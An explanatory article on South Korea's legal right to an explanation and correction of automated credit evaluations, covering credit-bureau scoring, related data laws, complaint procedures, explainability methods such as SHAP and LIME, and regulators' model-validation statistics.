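# South Korea's right to an explanation of automated credit decisions

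## The 2020 law and the bodies that apply it

People in South Korea can ask a credit bureau or lender whether a computer alone assessed their credit, what the result was, and which criteria and data produced it. They can also submit favourable information, ask the firm to correct wrong or outdated data, and ask for a new result. These rights, which Koreans call the response right (*daeeunggwon*), are in Article 36-2 of the *Credit Information Use and Protection Act* (2020), or Credit Information Act, and took effect on 5 August 2020.

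### How lenders score an applicant

A loan applicant in Korea usually has two scores. One comes from a credit bureau, a licensed company that scores people and sells the scores to lenders. The lender calculates the other itself.

The bureau's score runs from 1 to 1,000. Bureaus used to sort people into ten grades, so a borrower who narrowly missed a grade was grouped with everyone in the grade below. The government switched to points on 1 January 2021 to reduce this threshold effect, as the Financial Services Commission (FSC) explained in *Government Prepares to Introduce Points-Based Personal Credit Scoring System* (2020). The FSC is the government body that makes financial policy and rules.

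Korea Credit Bureau (KCB) publishes an account of how it scores people, in which a higher score means a better chance of avoiding serious default, such as arrears of 90 days or more, over the next year (KCB, 2023). KCB draws on records from lenders and from Korea Credit Information Services, the central registry that pools data on loans, arrears and unpaid taxes. For people with no history of long arrears, the average weights are 38% for the kinds of credit they use, 24% for current debt, 21% for repayment history, 9% for length of credit history and 8% for data they register themselves, such as pension contributions and phone bills. An unpaid ₩100,000 begins to count after five business days, though KCB disregards a single late payment of under 30 days and under ₩300,000. Arrears of 90 days or more can lower the score for five years after the person has paid.

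| KCB score | People at the end of 2021 | Share who fell 90 days or more behind during 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 950 and above | 10.6 million | 0.04% |
| 900–949 | 8.9 million | 0.10% |
| 850–899 | 4.3 million | 0.22% |
| 800–849 | 3.3 million | 0.40% |
| 750–799 | 5.6 million | 0.78% |
| 700–749 | 7.6 million | 1.91% |
| 600–699 | 5.3 million | 4.39% |
| 300–599 | 1.1 million | 17.39% |
| Below 300 | 1.8 million | 94.44% |

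KCB calculated the arrears rates only for people with normal financial dealings. The score separates good risks from bad ones very sharply at both ends of the scale, but scores in the middle are harder to interpret. KCB's counts of loan and card customers imply that at least 5.4 million of the 7.6 million people in the 700–749 band had neither a loan nor a card, so a score in that range often reflects a lack of data. Asia Economy's *Credit Evaluation System Reform Begins* quotes KCB's head of research, Choi Cheok, on the same problem: people with thin credit files, among them the elderly, young adults and homemakers, averaged 710 points at the end of 2024, while 28.6% of everyone assessed scored 950 or more. For someone with a thin file, the chance to submit favourable information may be more useful than the explanation.

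The lender feeds the bureau's score, credit records and its own dealings with the customer into an internal credit scoring system. KCB distinguishes the application score, which lenders use for new loans and cards, from the behaviour score, which they recalculate at intervals to decide whether to extend a loan, change its rate or raise a card limit. The lender then combines its internal score with the applicant's job and income to decide on approval, limit and interest rate. KCB describes its score as one reference point among several. At the end of 2022, 243 institutions used it, 25 of them banks. A few regulations depend directly on the score. The rules on issuing credit cards, for instance, set a minimum score that came to 591 KCB points.

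Lenders can rate the same person quite differently. Park, in *Even with the Same Credit Score, Credit Ratings Differ by Bank*, followed an office worker with a bureau score of 842. One bank required 940 points for its top two grades and an interest rate in the 2% range, while another offered the same terms at 842. Some lenders also use non-financial data. Kakao Bank, an internet bank, built a scoring model on such data, and Jeong (2026) reports that it has lent an extra ₩1.2 trillion through the model to customers with middling or low credit.

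The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which examines financial firms, noted that a bank's own grade is an important factor in a loan's rate and limit, in an announcement covered by Bu in *Exercise Your Right to Respond to Personal Credit Evaluation*. Only the bank can explain that grade, so an applicant it has turned down may learn little from the bureau alone.

### The data three laws

The Credit Information Act dates from 1995, according to the reporter 채 (2026), in *금융위, 30년 묵은 '신용정보 동의' 규제 푼다…"화석 규제 틀 근본 재검토*. The response right entered it as part of a much wider deal on data. On 9 January 2020 the National Assembly amended three statutes together, which Lee & Ko's *Major Amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act Passed by National Assembly* (2020), a law firm's briefing, calls the "Three Data Laws":

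- the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), the general privacy law;
- the Network Act, which governs online services and at the time had privacy rules of its own;
- the Credit Information Act, which covers the data that firms use to judge creditworthiness.

Businesses had long complained that the law favoured protection and made data hard to use, and that scattered supervisors and duplicate rules left them unsure what to follow. *데이터 3법 개정의 의미와 추후 과제* (김, 2020) recounts that lawmakers accepted this criticism. The government promulgated the credit amendment on 4 February 2020 as Act No. 16957. The cabinet approved the enforcement decree, which fills in much of the detail, only on 28 July, eight days before the new rules took effect, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Approves Revised Rules to Promote Digital New Deal Initiative* (2020).

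The 2020 amendment gave firms freer use of pseudonymised data, which identifies a person only when combined with additional information. They may use it without consent for statistics, research and public records, and under the Act these purposes include commercial market research and industrial research. The amendment also made it easier to found a credit bureau, let existing bureaus sell data analysis and consulting, and created a licence for MyData, a service that gathers a person's financial data from many firms at that person's request.

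Individuals gained the right to ask for an explanation and object, the right to transfer their data between firms, and consent forms graded by how sensitive the data are. The Financial Services Commission listed these changes in *Revision Bill on Credit Information Act Moves Ahead at National Assembly* (2019) and said they would bring Korean rules closer to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Punitive damages for data breaches rose from three times the loss to five. The ceiling on penalties rose from 3% of the revenue connected with a violation to 3% of total revenue, according to *금융사 개인정보 유출 과징금 손질⋯피해 규모 따라 세분화* (도, 2026).

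The two parts of this bargain are less connected than they look. Under Article 40-3 of the Act, the response right does not apply to pseudonymised information. This does not affect applicants who want to understand their scores, since a score has to belong to a known person. But someone whose pseudonymised records a bureau used to develop its model cannot use Article 36-2 to ask about it. 김 records wider doubts from the time of the amendment about privacy, vague concepts and rules that still overlapped.

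### What the FSC wanted the rights for

The FSC had prepared most of this during 2018. *데이터 경제 활성화를 위한 신용정보산업 선진화 방안* (2018), its plan for the credit information industry published that November, lists the earlier steps. In January the FSC proposed a reform of credit scoring, including a right to have a result explained. A general data plan followed in March, the right to respond to profiling in May and MyData in July. Kim Byung-wook, a lawmaker of the governing Democratic Party, introduced the bill on 15 November.

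The FSC's July 2018 plan, *소비자 중심의 금융혁신을 위한 금융분야 마이데이터 산업 도입방안*, contains the fullest statement of purpose. The FSC argued that people were finding it harder to control their own data, and that financial firms knew far more about their products than customers did. An annex summarises the May proposal on profiling, by which the FSC meant automated processing that analyses or predicts a person's character, behaviour or tastes. The FSC accepted that firms needed profiling to design products and manage customers, but thought that profiling without safeguards could infringe people's rights. It took the GDPR as its example.

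The FSC wanted everyone to be able to demand an explanation, a correction and a fresh assessment of their credit score, whether or not a lender had refused them. This goes beyond Article 36 of the Act, which lets a person ask which credit information led to a refusal. The FSC also proposed similar rights for other transactions based on automated assessment, such as tailored card benefits and automatic insurance pricing.

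The FSC also had reason to doubt that people would use such rights unaided. The July plan cites a 2014 survey in which 38.2% of people knew they could inspect their personal data, 22.4% knew they could have it corrected or deleted, and only about 7% had ever inspected it. The FSC therefore decided to let MyData firms exercise the response right on a customer's behalf, and Article 39-3 of the Act now allows people to delegate requests for explanation and correction to a representative.

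### MyData and the right to move data

Before MyData, most Korean financial apps stored their customers' login details, signed in as the customer and copied data off the screen. The FSC considered this a security risk. Article 33-2 now lets a person require a financial firm to send their data, in a form that computers can process, to themselves, a MyData company, certain other firms or a credit bureau. A MyData company needs a licence from the FSC but only ₩500 million in capital, according to *Data privacy laws in Korea's fintech landscape*, a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim. The service started on 5 January 2022.

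By the end of July 2026, 57 firms were running MyData services. Financial News' *We Will Ease Regulations on AI Adoption"... FSC Releases MyData Development Plan* (2026) reports 189.99 million users and 1.6252 trillion data transfers. 도 (2026), in *AI가 대신 금리인하 요구하고 대환대출까지⋯‘금융비서’ 나온다*, describes the user figure as cumulative sign-ups, so a customer with four apps is presumably counted four times. The figure cannot be a count of different people, since KCB had scores for only 49 million at the end of 2022. The FSC now plans to open MyData to sole proprietors and to let AI agents act for customers.

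All these transfers involve data that customers supplied or that arose from their dealings with a firm. Article 33-2 excludes information that the firm generated from those data, such as a bureau's credit score or a lender's own scoring result, both examples from the FSC's July 2018 plan. A customer can use this right to send a record of card payments to an app, but needs Article 36-2 to get the bank's internal grade or the reasons for it. The two rights can still be used together. For example, someone who transfers evidence of regular payments to KCB may gain points through the 8% of the score that is based on self-registered data.

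### Who does what

The FSC writes the detailed rules under the Act and licenses credit bureaus and MyData companies. The FSS examines financial firms and handles consumers' complaints. According to Asia Economy's *Up to 3 Free Credit Checks Per Year*, a person who disagrees with a credit rating should first ask the bureau's customer centre for an explanation, and can then complain to an FSS unit that handles grievances about credit evaluation. Under Article 38, a person who disputes a financial firm's response to a request to correct credit data can turn to the FSC, which can have the governor of the FSS examine the claim and can then order the firm to correct the data.

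Credit bureaus and lenders must answer the requests themselves. In 2018 three companies scored individuals, NICE, KCB and SCI. By 2025 there were four general bureaus for individuals and two more that specialised in non-financial data, according to the verification committee that reviews their models (개인신용평가체계 검증위원회, 2025).

The Personal Information Protection Commission enforces PIPA. The 2020 amendments made it a central government agency with powers of investigation. It also supervises ordinary commercial companies that handle credit information, while the FSC continues to supervise financial firms. In credit matters, the Credit Information Act takes precedence as the special law. PIPA, which has its own article on fully automated decisions, applies where that Act has no rule. Article 36-2 and the provisions that divide supervision between the two commissions were still in place after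 the February 2024 amendment, according to the list of articles from the Financial Services Commission (2024).

### What counts as an automated evaluation

The right to an explanation depends on the term "automated evaluation". Article 2(14) of the Credit Information Act defines this as a firm's assessment of a person by processing credit information and other data only with computers or similar devices, without any employee taking part. If an employee does take part, the applicant can still ask whether a computer alone made the assessment, but Article 36-2 gives the applicant no claim to the result, the criteria or the base information, which is the Act's term for the personal data behind an automated evaluation.

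The definition covers the assessment and does not mention the loan decision that follows. A score that a computer produced alone should therefore remain an automated evaluation even if a loan officer reads it before approving or refusing the loan. The law is less clear when the officer takes part in the assessment, because the definition does not specify how much an employee must do. An officer who spends an hour on a file and one who clicks to confirm the computer's grade could both count as taking part, so a lender could argue that a largely automatic process falls outside the right.

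## Asking for an explanation and contesting the result

Borrowers usually cannot tell whether an employee took part in assessing them, so they start a request under Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act by asking. They can ask a credit bureau about their score, and a lender about its decision to begin or continue a financial transaction with them and the terms it set.

### What the firm has to explain

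The Act leaves the Enforcement Decree to specify which lenders have to answer and which transactions count. Banks and card companies already take requests. Bu describes the procedure at banks, and BC Card publishes one form for explanations and another for corrections. In January 2026 the cabinet approved an amendment to the decree, and Shin & Kim's *세종 Financial Regulation Review* (2026) lists the main changes. One confirms that crypto-asset businesses are providers and users of credit information, but none concerns the right to a response under Article 36-2. Crypto-asset businesses have to answer under that article only if the decree also names them for that purpose.

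If a computer alone made the evaluation, the borrower can demand the result, the key criteria and an overview of the base information. The words "key" and "overview" mean that the borrower cannot use this article to get the full formula or data file. Other articles give people more access to the data. They can inspect credit information that a firm holds about them under Article 38, and under Article 39 they can see their bureau score and the credit information behind it for free at least once a year.

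According to Bu, the supervisory regulations also entitle borrowers to know the reflection ratios, meaning how heavily the information counts. BC Card's explanation form has entries for the result, the key criteria and the overview, but none for the ratios. It also has no separate entry for whether a computer alone made the evaluation, although its introduction mentions that customers may ask this. Customers who want either answer would do well to write the question on the form.

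The Act sets no deadline for the explanation. It leaves the procedure to the decree, including how a firm tells someone that it has rejected a request.

### Submitting information and asking for a new result

Borrowers who disagree with the result can submit information that they consider favourable. BC Card's correction form gives the example of health insurance premiums paid without arrears between two dates. The Act provides for correction, deletion and recalculation when the base information is wrong or out of date, but not for recalculation after someone submits favourable information. A young worker with an accurate but almost empty file could therefore submit proof of two years of insurance payments and still have no express right to a new score. BC Card's form likewise has a space for favourable information, but its request for recalculation refers only to corrected errors.

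*인공지능(AI) 기반 신용평가 시스템(CSS) 규제 방향 연구*, Jang's paper on regulating AI credit scoring, reports that people made 82 objections to a credit bureau from 2020 to 2022, 56 of them in the first year, and that the bureau accepted none. Jang attributes the figures to NICE in a footnote and to KCB in a table, so it is unclear which bureau they describe. The zero acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. In 28 cases the person questioned the reasons for their current grade, and in 20 the person asked how to raise it. A bureau can answer many such questions properly without changing a score, but this bureau also accepted none of the other 34 objections.

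On BC Card's correction form, the customer enters the existing information, the change they want and supporting evidence. BC Card accepts corrections only to data it collected itself. If the data came from another financial firm through a bureau or the central registry, the customer must ask that firm to correct it. Article 36-2 contains no such exception, though it leaves the procedure to the decree. BC Card has a practical reason for the rule, since it cannot check another lender's ledger, but the customer must get the correction from one firm and the recalculation from another.

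### When the firm may refuse

The Credit Information Act gives firms two grounds for refusing any of these requests, and lets the decree add similar ones:

- a law provides otherwise, or the firm has to refuse in order to meet a legal obligation, as when a customer asks a bank to delete a record that a statute requires it to keep;
- accepting the request would make it difficult to establish or maintain a financial or other commercial relationship.

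According to BC Card's explanation form, the company may also refuse a correction that contradicts the facts, and it may refuse a customer who exercises the rights in Article 36-2 three or more times over the same transaction.

This limit could affect an ordinary dispute. A customer might ask for an explanation, then for a correction and recalculation, and then for an explanation of the new result. That would be three requests about the same transaction, although the customer had a new reason for each. The form refers to exercising the rights "repeatedly", which supports counting only repeats of the same request, but it gives no method of counting. Customers can protect themselves by putting as much as possible into one request.

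The difficult-relationship ground for refusal is the loosest of the four. On a narrow reading, it covers requests that would stop the firm from dealing with the customer who made them. For example, someone who asks a bank to delete their income records may leave it with too little information to approve a loan. This reading would rarely cover a request for an explanation, because a bank can tell applicants why their scores are low and still lend to them.

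On a wide reading, a lender could argue that applicants who know its criteria will change their behaviour just to pass. Its model would then predict arrears less well, and lending in general would become harder. The wording allows this argument because it does not limit the difficulty to the firm's relationship with the person who made the request or specify how serious the difficulty must be. Jang criticises the grounds for refusal as sweeping and calls for specific criteria.

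The narrow reading is still more convincing. Lenders treat their scoring systems as trade secrets, as Jang notes, but the Act already protects the details by limiting the explanation to key criteria and an overview. If a general risk of gaming justified refusal, a lender could refuse every request for an explanation.

### Notice of a refusal and correction of data

Two older articles of the Credit Information Act help borrowers whose problem is with the data. Both apply whether or not an employee took part in the assessment.

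| | Article 36-2 | Article 36 | Article 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A computer alone made the evaluation | A lender refused or ended a transaction because of data from a bureau or registry | A firm holds inaccurate credit data |
| Whom to ask | The bureau or lender that made the evaluation | The lender for the data, then the bureau or registry to verify them | The firm that holds the data |
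| What the person can get | An explanation, a correction and a recalculation | The data behind the refusal and a check of their accuracy | Correction or deletion |
| Time limit in the Act | None | 60 days to dispute accuracy | Seven days for notice of the outcome |
| Appeal to the FSC | None in the article | Through the Article 38 procedure | Yes |

Once the lender has disclosed the information behind a refusal, Article 36 gives the applicant 60 days to ask the bureau or registry that supplied the information to verify it. The lender does not have to disclose its criteria. The article also does not cover a refusal based only on the lender's own records, such as a missed payment at the same bank.

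Article 38 has the strongest procedure. If a request for correction has justifiable grounds, the firm must immediately stop using and supplying the disputed data while it investigates. It must correct or delete any data that it finds to be wrong or cannot verify, so the borrower does not have to prove the error conclusively. The firm must then notify everyone who obtained the data in the previous six months and anyone the borrower names. It has seven days to tell the borrower the outcome, but the Act does not specify when those days begin, so the deadline might not limit how long the investigation takes.

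A borrower who disputes the outcome can then appeal to the Financial Services Commission, or to the Personal Information Protection Commission if the firm is an ordinary commercial company.

This appeal does not appear to cover a refused explanation. Article 38 allows an appeal against the outcome of a request for correction, and Article 36-2 does not refer to Article 38. Article 36 expressly adopts the Article 38 procedure, which suggests that lawmakers would have done the same in Article 36-2 if they had wanted the appeal to apply there. A borrower whose bank refuses to explain the grade it assigned can complain to the FSS, but the Act provides no specific way to obtain an order requiring the bank to explain. If the bank refuses to correct base information, the borrower can make the same request under Article 38 and gain the right to appeal.

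### An invented case of another firm's mistake

Suppose a borrower named Han applies to Bank A for a ₩10 million loan, and the bank refuses on the basis of an automated evaluation. Han's file records that Han fell 100 days behind on a ₩600,000 bill from Card Company B. In fact, Han paid on time, but B credited the payment to another customer. B sent the false record to a credit bureau, where Bank A obtained it.

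Article 35-3 requires lenders named in the decree to notify customers before reporting their arrears to a bureau or registry, so Han should have received a warning. The notice must include the amount, the date from which the lender counts the arrears and the date on which it expects the record to be registered. But if B used an old address, Han might learn of the record only after Bank A's refusal.

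Han could then proceed as follows:

1. Ask Bank A for an explanation under Article 36-2 and for the information behind the refusal under Article 36. The notice under Article 36 identifies the arrears record and starts the 60 days.
2. Ask B to correct the record under Article 38. B has the payment ledger and made the mistake, so it has to investigate and correct its own data. Han should name Bank A and the bureau as parties to notify, in case either obtained the record more than six months ago.
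3. Ask the bureau, within the 60 days, to verify the record. The bureau must delete it if it cannot confirm that the arrears existed.
4. Ask the bureau to recalculate its score, and then ask Bank A to recalculate its grade. B has nothing to recalculate, because it did not assess this application.

The order matters in the last step, because if Bank A recalculated first it would still be using the bureau's old score.

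Han could get stuck at several points. If B insists that the record is correct, Han can appeal to the FSC. If B corrects it but Bank A is slow to recalculate, the Act sets no deadline and Article 36-2 gives Han no appeal. If B has sold the supposed debt, Han may first need to find out who holds it now. Article 39-2 lets people see the central registry's records of changes in their creditors.

A better grade would not guarantee Han the loan. Han can ask for a new evaluation result, but Article 36-2 does not oblige the bank to reopen the application, and the bank will also consider Han's job and income. The correction is still worth pursuing, because the false record could otherwise lower Han's bureau score for years.

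### The limits of Article 36-2 and the general privacy law

Han's case depends on a factual error. A borrower with accurate data who thinks the model is unfair has much weaker grounds for contesting the result. The heading of Article 36-2 in the Financial Services Commission's English list of articles mentions "raising objections", but the article gives no general right to object. Borrowers cannot refuse automated evaluation or demand that an employee review the result. They may learn how heavily the model weights their debts, but they have no right to dispute that weight.

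PIPA offers some of these rights. Its Article 37-2, in force since 15 March 2024, covers decisions that a fully automated system makes by processing personal data. People can ask for an explanation or a review of such a decision. If it significantly affects their rights or duties, they can also object to it, according to the English text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*. Shin & Kim summarised the firm's duties under the PIPA decree in March 2024:

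- **Explanation:** the firm must explain, in an understandable way, the result, the main types of personal data it used, how they influenced the decision and how it processed them.
- **Review:** if the person submits an opinion or more data, the firm must consider whether it can take them into account and report the outcome without delay.
- **Refusal:** the firm must either stop applying the decision or process the case again with human involvement.

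Shin & Kim report that, under PIPA, the Personal Information Protection Commission treats a decision as fully automated if human involvement is only a formality, such as routine sign-off, but not if someone with proper authority has a real part in the decision. The Credit Information Act has its own definition, so this interpretation does not settle how the FSC or a court would read that Act, but a borrower could cite it by analogy.

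The right to refuse has large exceptions. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) lists decisions made with the person's consent, under a law, or as necessary to enter into or perform a contract. Shin & Kim add that the person must have been clearly told about the automated decision, such as in a consent form or contract, unless a law clearly provides for the decision. A loan application would often meet these conditions. The applicant could still ask for an explanation or review, but the firm may decline for a legitimate reason, such as a risk of unfair harm to someone else's life or property.

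The credit law reaches further than PIPA in one respect, because Article 36-2 expressly covers a credit bureau's score. Jang notes that PIPA's rights apply only to the final decision and not to assessments made before it, which could leave out such a score. The EU had a similar problem with the GDPR until its Court of Justice ruled that automated scoring by SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, was itself a decision because banks relied on the scores so heavily.

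It is less certain whether a borrower can combine the two laws. In Baker McKenzie's view, Article 36-2 takes precedence over PIPA's Article 37-2 in automated credit evaluation. Under Article 3-2 of the Credit Information Act, however, the credit law displaces PIPA only where it "expressly" provides otherwise. Baker McKenzie's view is persuasive for explanations, since Article 36-2 has detailed rules on them. It is weaker for review and refusal, because Article 36-2 mentions neither, and one could argue that it therefore does not "expressly" replace PIPA's rights to them.

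The argument over the right to refuse would make little difference to most loan applicants. Under the PIPA decree, human reprocessing follows from a valid refusal, and the contract exception would often prevent one. The right to a review could matter more. If it applied to credit evaluations, a lender that received favourable information would have to consider it and tell the borrower whether it had made a difference, which Article 36-2 does not expressly require.

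## Preparing the explanation and checking the scoring model

A firm that receives a request under Article 36-2 must turn a computer's output into reasons the customer can follow. The explanation must cover the result, the key criteria and an overview of the base information. According to Bu's account of the FSC's supervisory regulation, it must also cover how much weight the information carries.

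The firm must first establish which result the customer means, since a lender may hold both an application score and a behaviour score for the same person. On BC Card's request form, *자동화평가 결과에 대한 설명요구서*, customers write the result they want explained, with guidance from the company. BC Card's correction form divides the base information into five categories: identity, transactions, creditworthiness, capacity for credit, and other data. A list of such categories might count as an "overview", but a customer could not learn from it that one late payment in March lowered the grade.

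The firm also needs the data as they stood on the day of the evaluation. KCB, for example, uses card spending and loan repayments from the latest year. If it ran the same model again a few months later, the score could change for reasons unrelated to the disputed result.

### The weights that firms publish

Some weights are already public. BC Card scores sole proprietors, people who run a business without incorporating it, and its website gives these weights:

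- repayment history, 33.4%;
- loans, 28.1%;
- cards, 21.9%;
- merchant profile, 11.2%;
- merchant sales, 5.3%.

The verification committee (개인신용평가체계 검증위원회, 2025) checked this page against the disclosure rules in Article 31 of the Credit Information Act and the enforcement decree and found it adequate.

KCB publishes two sets of weights for its personal score, because arrears of 90 days or more change what best predicts the next default.

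| Part of the KCB score | People without long arrears | People with past long arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of credit used | 38% | 27% |
| Current debt | 24% | 25% |
| Repayment history | 21% | 32% |
| Length of credit history | 9% | 5% |
| Self-registered data | 8% | 11% |

In a footnote, KCB cautions that these percentages are group averages and that the weights can vary with a person's credit situation. It marks each factor with up to three arrows to show the direction and strength of its effect. For people without long arrears, continuing arrears and a new high-risk loan each get three downward arrows, while steady use of a debit card gets one upward arrow. The arrows are more useful to a borrower than the percentages because they show whether a behaviour helps or hurts.

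BC Card's single set of weights is a rougher guide because the company uses six models, three for offline merchants and three for online ones. It assigns people to a model according to their loans, arrears and online sales. One of the online models is for people with no record of online sales, and customers scored by it have little reason to think the general weights apply to them.

### Two borrowers with the same score

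A traditional scorecard awards points for each input and adds them up. The FSC's AI plan of August 2022, *금융권 인공지능(AI) 활용 활성화 및 신뢰확보 방안*, gives the example of ten points for no arrears in the past five years and five for one case of arrears. If nothing else changes, a borrower gains five points when their only case becomes more than five years old. Developers often build such scorecards with logistic regression, in which each input adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds that the borrower will repay. They then rescale those amounts into points.

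Suppose a lender scores applicants on four inputs worth up to 100 points in total, and publishes each input's share of those 100 points as its weight. Two applicants, Yoon and Seo, both score 62.

| Input | Published weight | Maximum points | Average applicant | Yoon | Seo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 40% | 40 | 36 | 40 | 14 |
| Current debt | 30% | 30 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 20% | 20 | 14 | 4 | 20 |
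| Registered pension and phone payments | 10% | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100** | **73** | **62** | **62** |

Both would conclude from the published weights that repayment history matters most. This is right for Seo, who lost 26 of the 38 missing points on repayment. Yoon has never paid late and lost no points there. Yoon's missing points come from a short credit history (16), debt (12) and unregistered payments (10). A letter that gave Yoon only the weights would be accurate, but it would draw attention to repayment, where Yoon has no points to gain.

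The breakdown also depends on the comparison the lender chooses. Yoon scores 11 points below the average applicant. The short history lowers the score by 10 points, the unregistered payments by 3 and the debt by 2, while the clean repayment record raises it by 4. Debt was the second-largest problem in the first comparison and is the smallest in this one, although neither Yoon's file nor the scorecard has changed. A lender that lists the "main reasons" for a score should therefore state what it compared the applicant with.

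The reason that affected the score most may not be the most useful one to the applicant. Yoon cannot quickly lengthen a credit history, but could register two years of pension payments and perhaps gain ten points.

### Explaining a machine-learning model

The scorecard is easy to break down because its points add up, but in a machine-learning model, the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose a model gives 80 points to an applicant with low debt and a long credit history. High debt alone would reduce the score to 74, and a short history alone would reduce it to 76, but the two together would reduce it to 56. Together they lower the score by 24 points, compared with 6 and 4 points separately.

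SHAP, a method that borrows from game theory, divides up the loss by introducing the inputs in every possible order and averaging the results:

1. If high debt comes first, it costs 6 points and the short history then costs 18.
2. If the short history comes first, it costs 4 points and the high debt then costs 20.
3. On average, high debt accounts for 13 points and the short history for 11, which add up to the full 24.

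This is a fair way to divide the loss, but it does not predict how much the applicant would gain by changing something. Paying off the debt would raise the score by 20 points, from 56 to 76, rather than by 13. A firm that presents SHAP figures as advice could mislead its customers.

Each input's contribution is also hard to calculate. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion possible orders, so software generally has to use samples or shortcuts. When two inputs carry much the same information, such as total debt and card debt, the share of the score attributed to each can also be fairly arbitrary.

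LIME, another common method, makes many small changes to one applicant's data, records the model's score for each version and fits a simple formula to those scores. The formula holds only for similar applicants, and its weights depend on how narrowly the analyst defines "similar".

A third method works backwards through a neural network. 원, 홍 and 배 (2021) tried it on loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform, in *신용 데이터의 이미지 변환을 활용한 합성곱 신경망과 설명 가능한 인공지능(XAI)을 이용한 개인신용평가*. They reduced 150 variables to 61 and arranged them as an image of eight by eight pixels, where a pixel's brightness represented a borrower's value for one variable. They then trained a convolutional neural network, a type of model designed for images, to separate borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. To explain a prediction, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back from the output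 through each layer to assign every pixel a share of responsibility for the prediction.

For one borrower the model classed as safe, the most influential inputs were home ownership, the number of accounts opened in the past 12 and 24 months, and the share of accounts without arrears. For another it classed as risky, they included mortgage accounts, revolving credit accounts and the FICO score, the standard American credit score. The number of accounts opened in the past 24 months was influential in both cases. A borrower told only that this number mattered would not know whether to open more accounts or fewer, so an explanation has to give the direction of an effect as well as its size.

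원 and colleagues support their results by noting that earlier researchers found several of the same variables important. This agreement makes the explanations plausible, but it does not test whether they describe what the model did. A stronger test would be to change the supposedly influential inputs and check whether the prediction moved as expected.

The results also suggest that a lender may gain little from a model that is harder to explain. On loans from 2019, the neural network was right in 67.3% of cases, compared with 65.2% to 66.0% for the simpler models. The test used one foreign platform and an unusual way of preparing the data, so Korean lenders may see larger gains. But a lender that gains only one or two percentage points should consider whether the improvement justifies weaker explanations.

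The FSC's August 2022 plan also discusses using a separate algorithm that imitates the original and is easier to explain. As an example of a possible standard, the FSC suggested that the two should agree on 90% of predictions. Among 10,000 applicants, they could then disagree on up to 1,000, many of whom would probably be close to the line between approval and refusal. Even when both algorithms reject an applicant, they might do so for different reasons, such as high debt in one and a short credit history in the other.

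### What the verification committee reviews

Customers cannot test a firm's model. Article 26-3 of the Credit Information Act assigns part of the testing to the verification committee. The central credit registry runs the committee, and the registry's head chairs it. The other members are experts in research, finance, law and consumer protection, according to the FSC's *｢AI 신용평가모형 검증체계｣ 및 ｢AI 보안 가이드라인｣ 주요내용*.

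The committee first reviewed personal scoring in the second half of 2020, then twice in 2021. Since 2022 it has reviewed sole-proprietor scoring in the first half of each year and personal scoring in the second. Its June 2025 report covers only sole proprietors, so it does not show how well the bureaus score ordinary borrowers. Before that report, the committee last reviewed personal scoring in the second half of 2024. It scheduled the next review for the second half of 2025, along with its first review of two bureaus that specialise in non-financial data.

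These reviews cover credit bureaus but not the internal models banks use to set their own grades. In 2022 the FSC planned to start its AI checks with the bureaus and consider lenders later, perhaps only those that applied. The bank's own grade, which often matters most to a loan applicant, therefore has no comparable outside check.

The content of a review depends on whether the model is new. In the first half of 2025 the committee divided its work as follows:

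| Area | New or rebuilt model | Model already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Design, development and validation | Yes | No |
| Model interpretation | Only if the model uses AI | No |
| Monitoring of accuracy and stability | No | Yes |
| Internal controls | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints and public disclosure | Yes | Yes |

The committee did not review interpretation for any of the eleven models it examined. Nine were already in use, including the AI models of KB Kookmin Card, Shinhan Card and Samsung Card, and the review did not cover interpretation for models already in use. The other two were new or rebuilt, but interpretation was not reviewed for them because both used logistic regression.

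The regular reviews could detect that the score had become less accurate, but they would not check whether its explanations had also become less accurate. This is a weakness for anyone who relies on Article 36-2, because an explanation method that worked when a bureau launched its model may work less well after the customers have changed. For instance, the bureau may still be comparing people with an outdated average.

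Partly to protect trade secrets, the committee worked from documents that the companies supplied on important items. It also left out of the public version any business secret whose disclosure could seriously harm a company's legitimate interests, as Article 28-2 of the supervisory regulation allows. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests, although they can read the results.

### The three statistics and BC Card's results

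The committee uses two statistics for how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones, and one for stability:

- **AR**, the accuracy ratio, is 100% if every bad borrower scores below every good one, and 0% if the ranking is no better than chance. The report treats 40% or more as adequate.
- **KS**, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the widest gap between the cumulative shares of bad and good borrowers. If 70% of bad borrowers but only 12% of good ones fall below a certain score, the gap there is 58 percentage points. The report treats 30% or more as adequate.
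- **PSI**, the population stability index, compares the spread of customers across grades with the spread when the company developed the model. Up to 0.1 is adequate, and above 0.25 the change is well outside the normal range.

To calculate PSI, the analyst takes the current share (*O*) and original share (*E*) of customers in each grade, computes (*O* − *E*) × ln(*O*/*E*), and adds up the results. At BC Card, grade 3 grew from 15.85% to 20.18% of customers, which adds about 0.0105 to the PSI. The total for all ten grades is 0.062, in line with the committee's figure.

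| BC Card's sole-proprietor score | AR | KS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers, at development | 73.76% | 57.98% | – |
| All customers, 2025 | 72.02% | 58.17% | 0.0624 |
| Bank sector | 69.53% | 56.10% | 0.0182 |
| Card sector | 48.23% | 35.43% | 0.0091 |
| Capital companies (non-bank lenders) | 36.03% | 26.53% | 0.0206 |
| Savings banks | 31.83% | 22.80% | 0.0129 |
| Customers with online enquiries that month | 47.54% | 34.36% | 0.2534 |

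The overall score passes easily, but it separates good and bad risks much less well among customers of capital companies and savings banks. Some of this is expected, because customers of one type of lender tend to resemble each other and are harder to rank. Even so, these customers' scores are a less reliable guide to their risk than the overall result suggests. In the card sector, the committee also found a better grade with a higher default rate than a worse one. It called for continued monitoring of the weak sectors. It attributed the high PSI for online enquiries to a small number of cases.

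PSI does not show the direction of a change. BC Card's top three grades grew from 25.9% to 35.9% of customers, yet the index stayed well below 0.1. The customers may have become safer, or the model may have started giving higher grades for the same risk, and PSI alone cannot distinguish the two. Despite the "stable" result, only 51.3% of customers had kept the same grade since the previous review, and 13.9% had moved by two grades or more.

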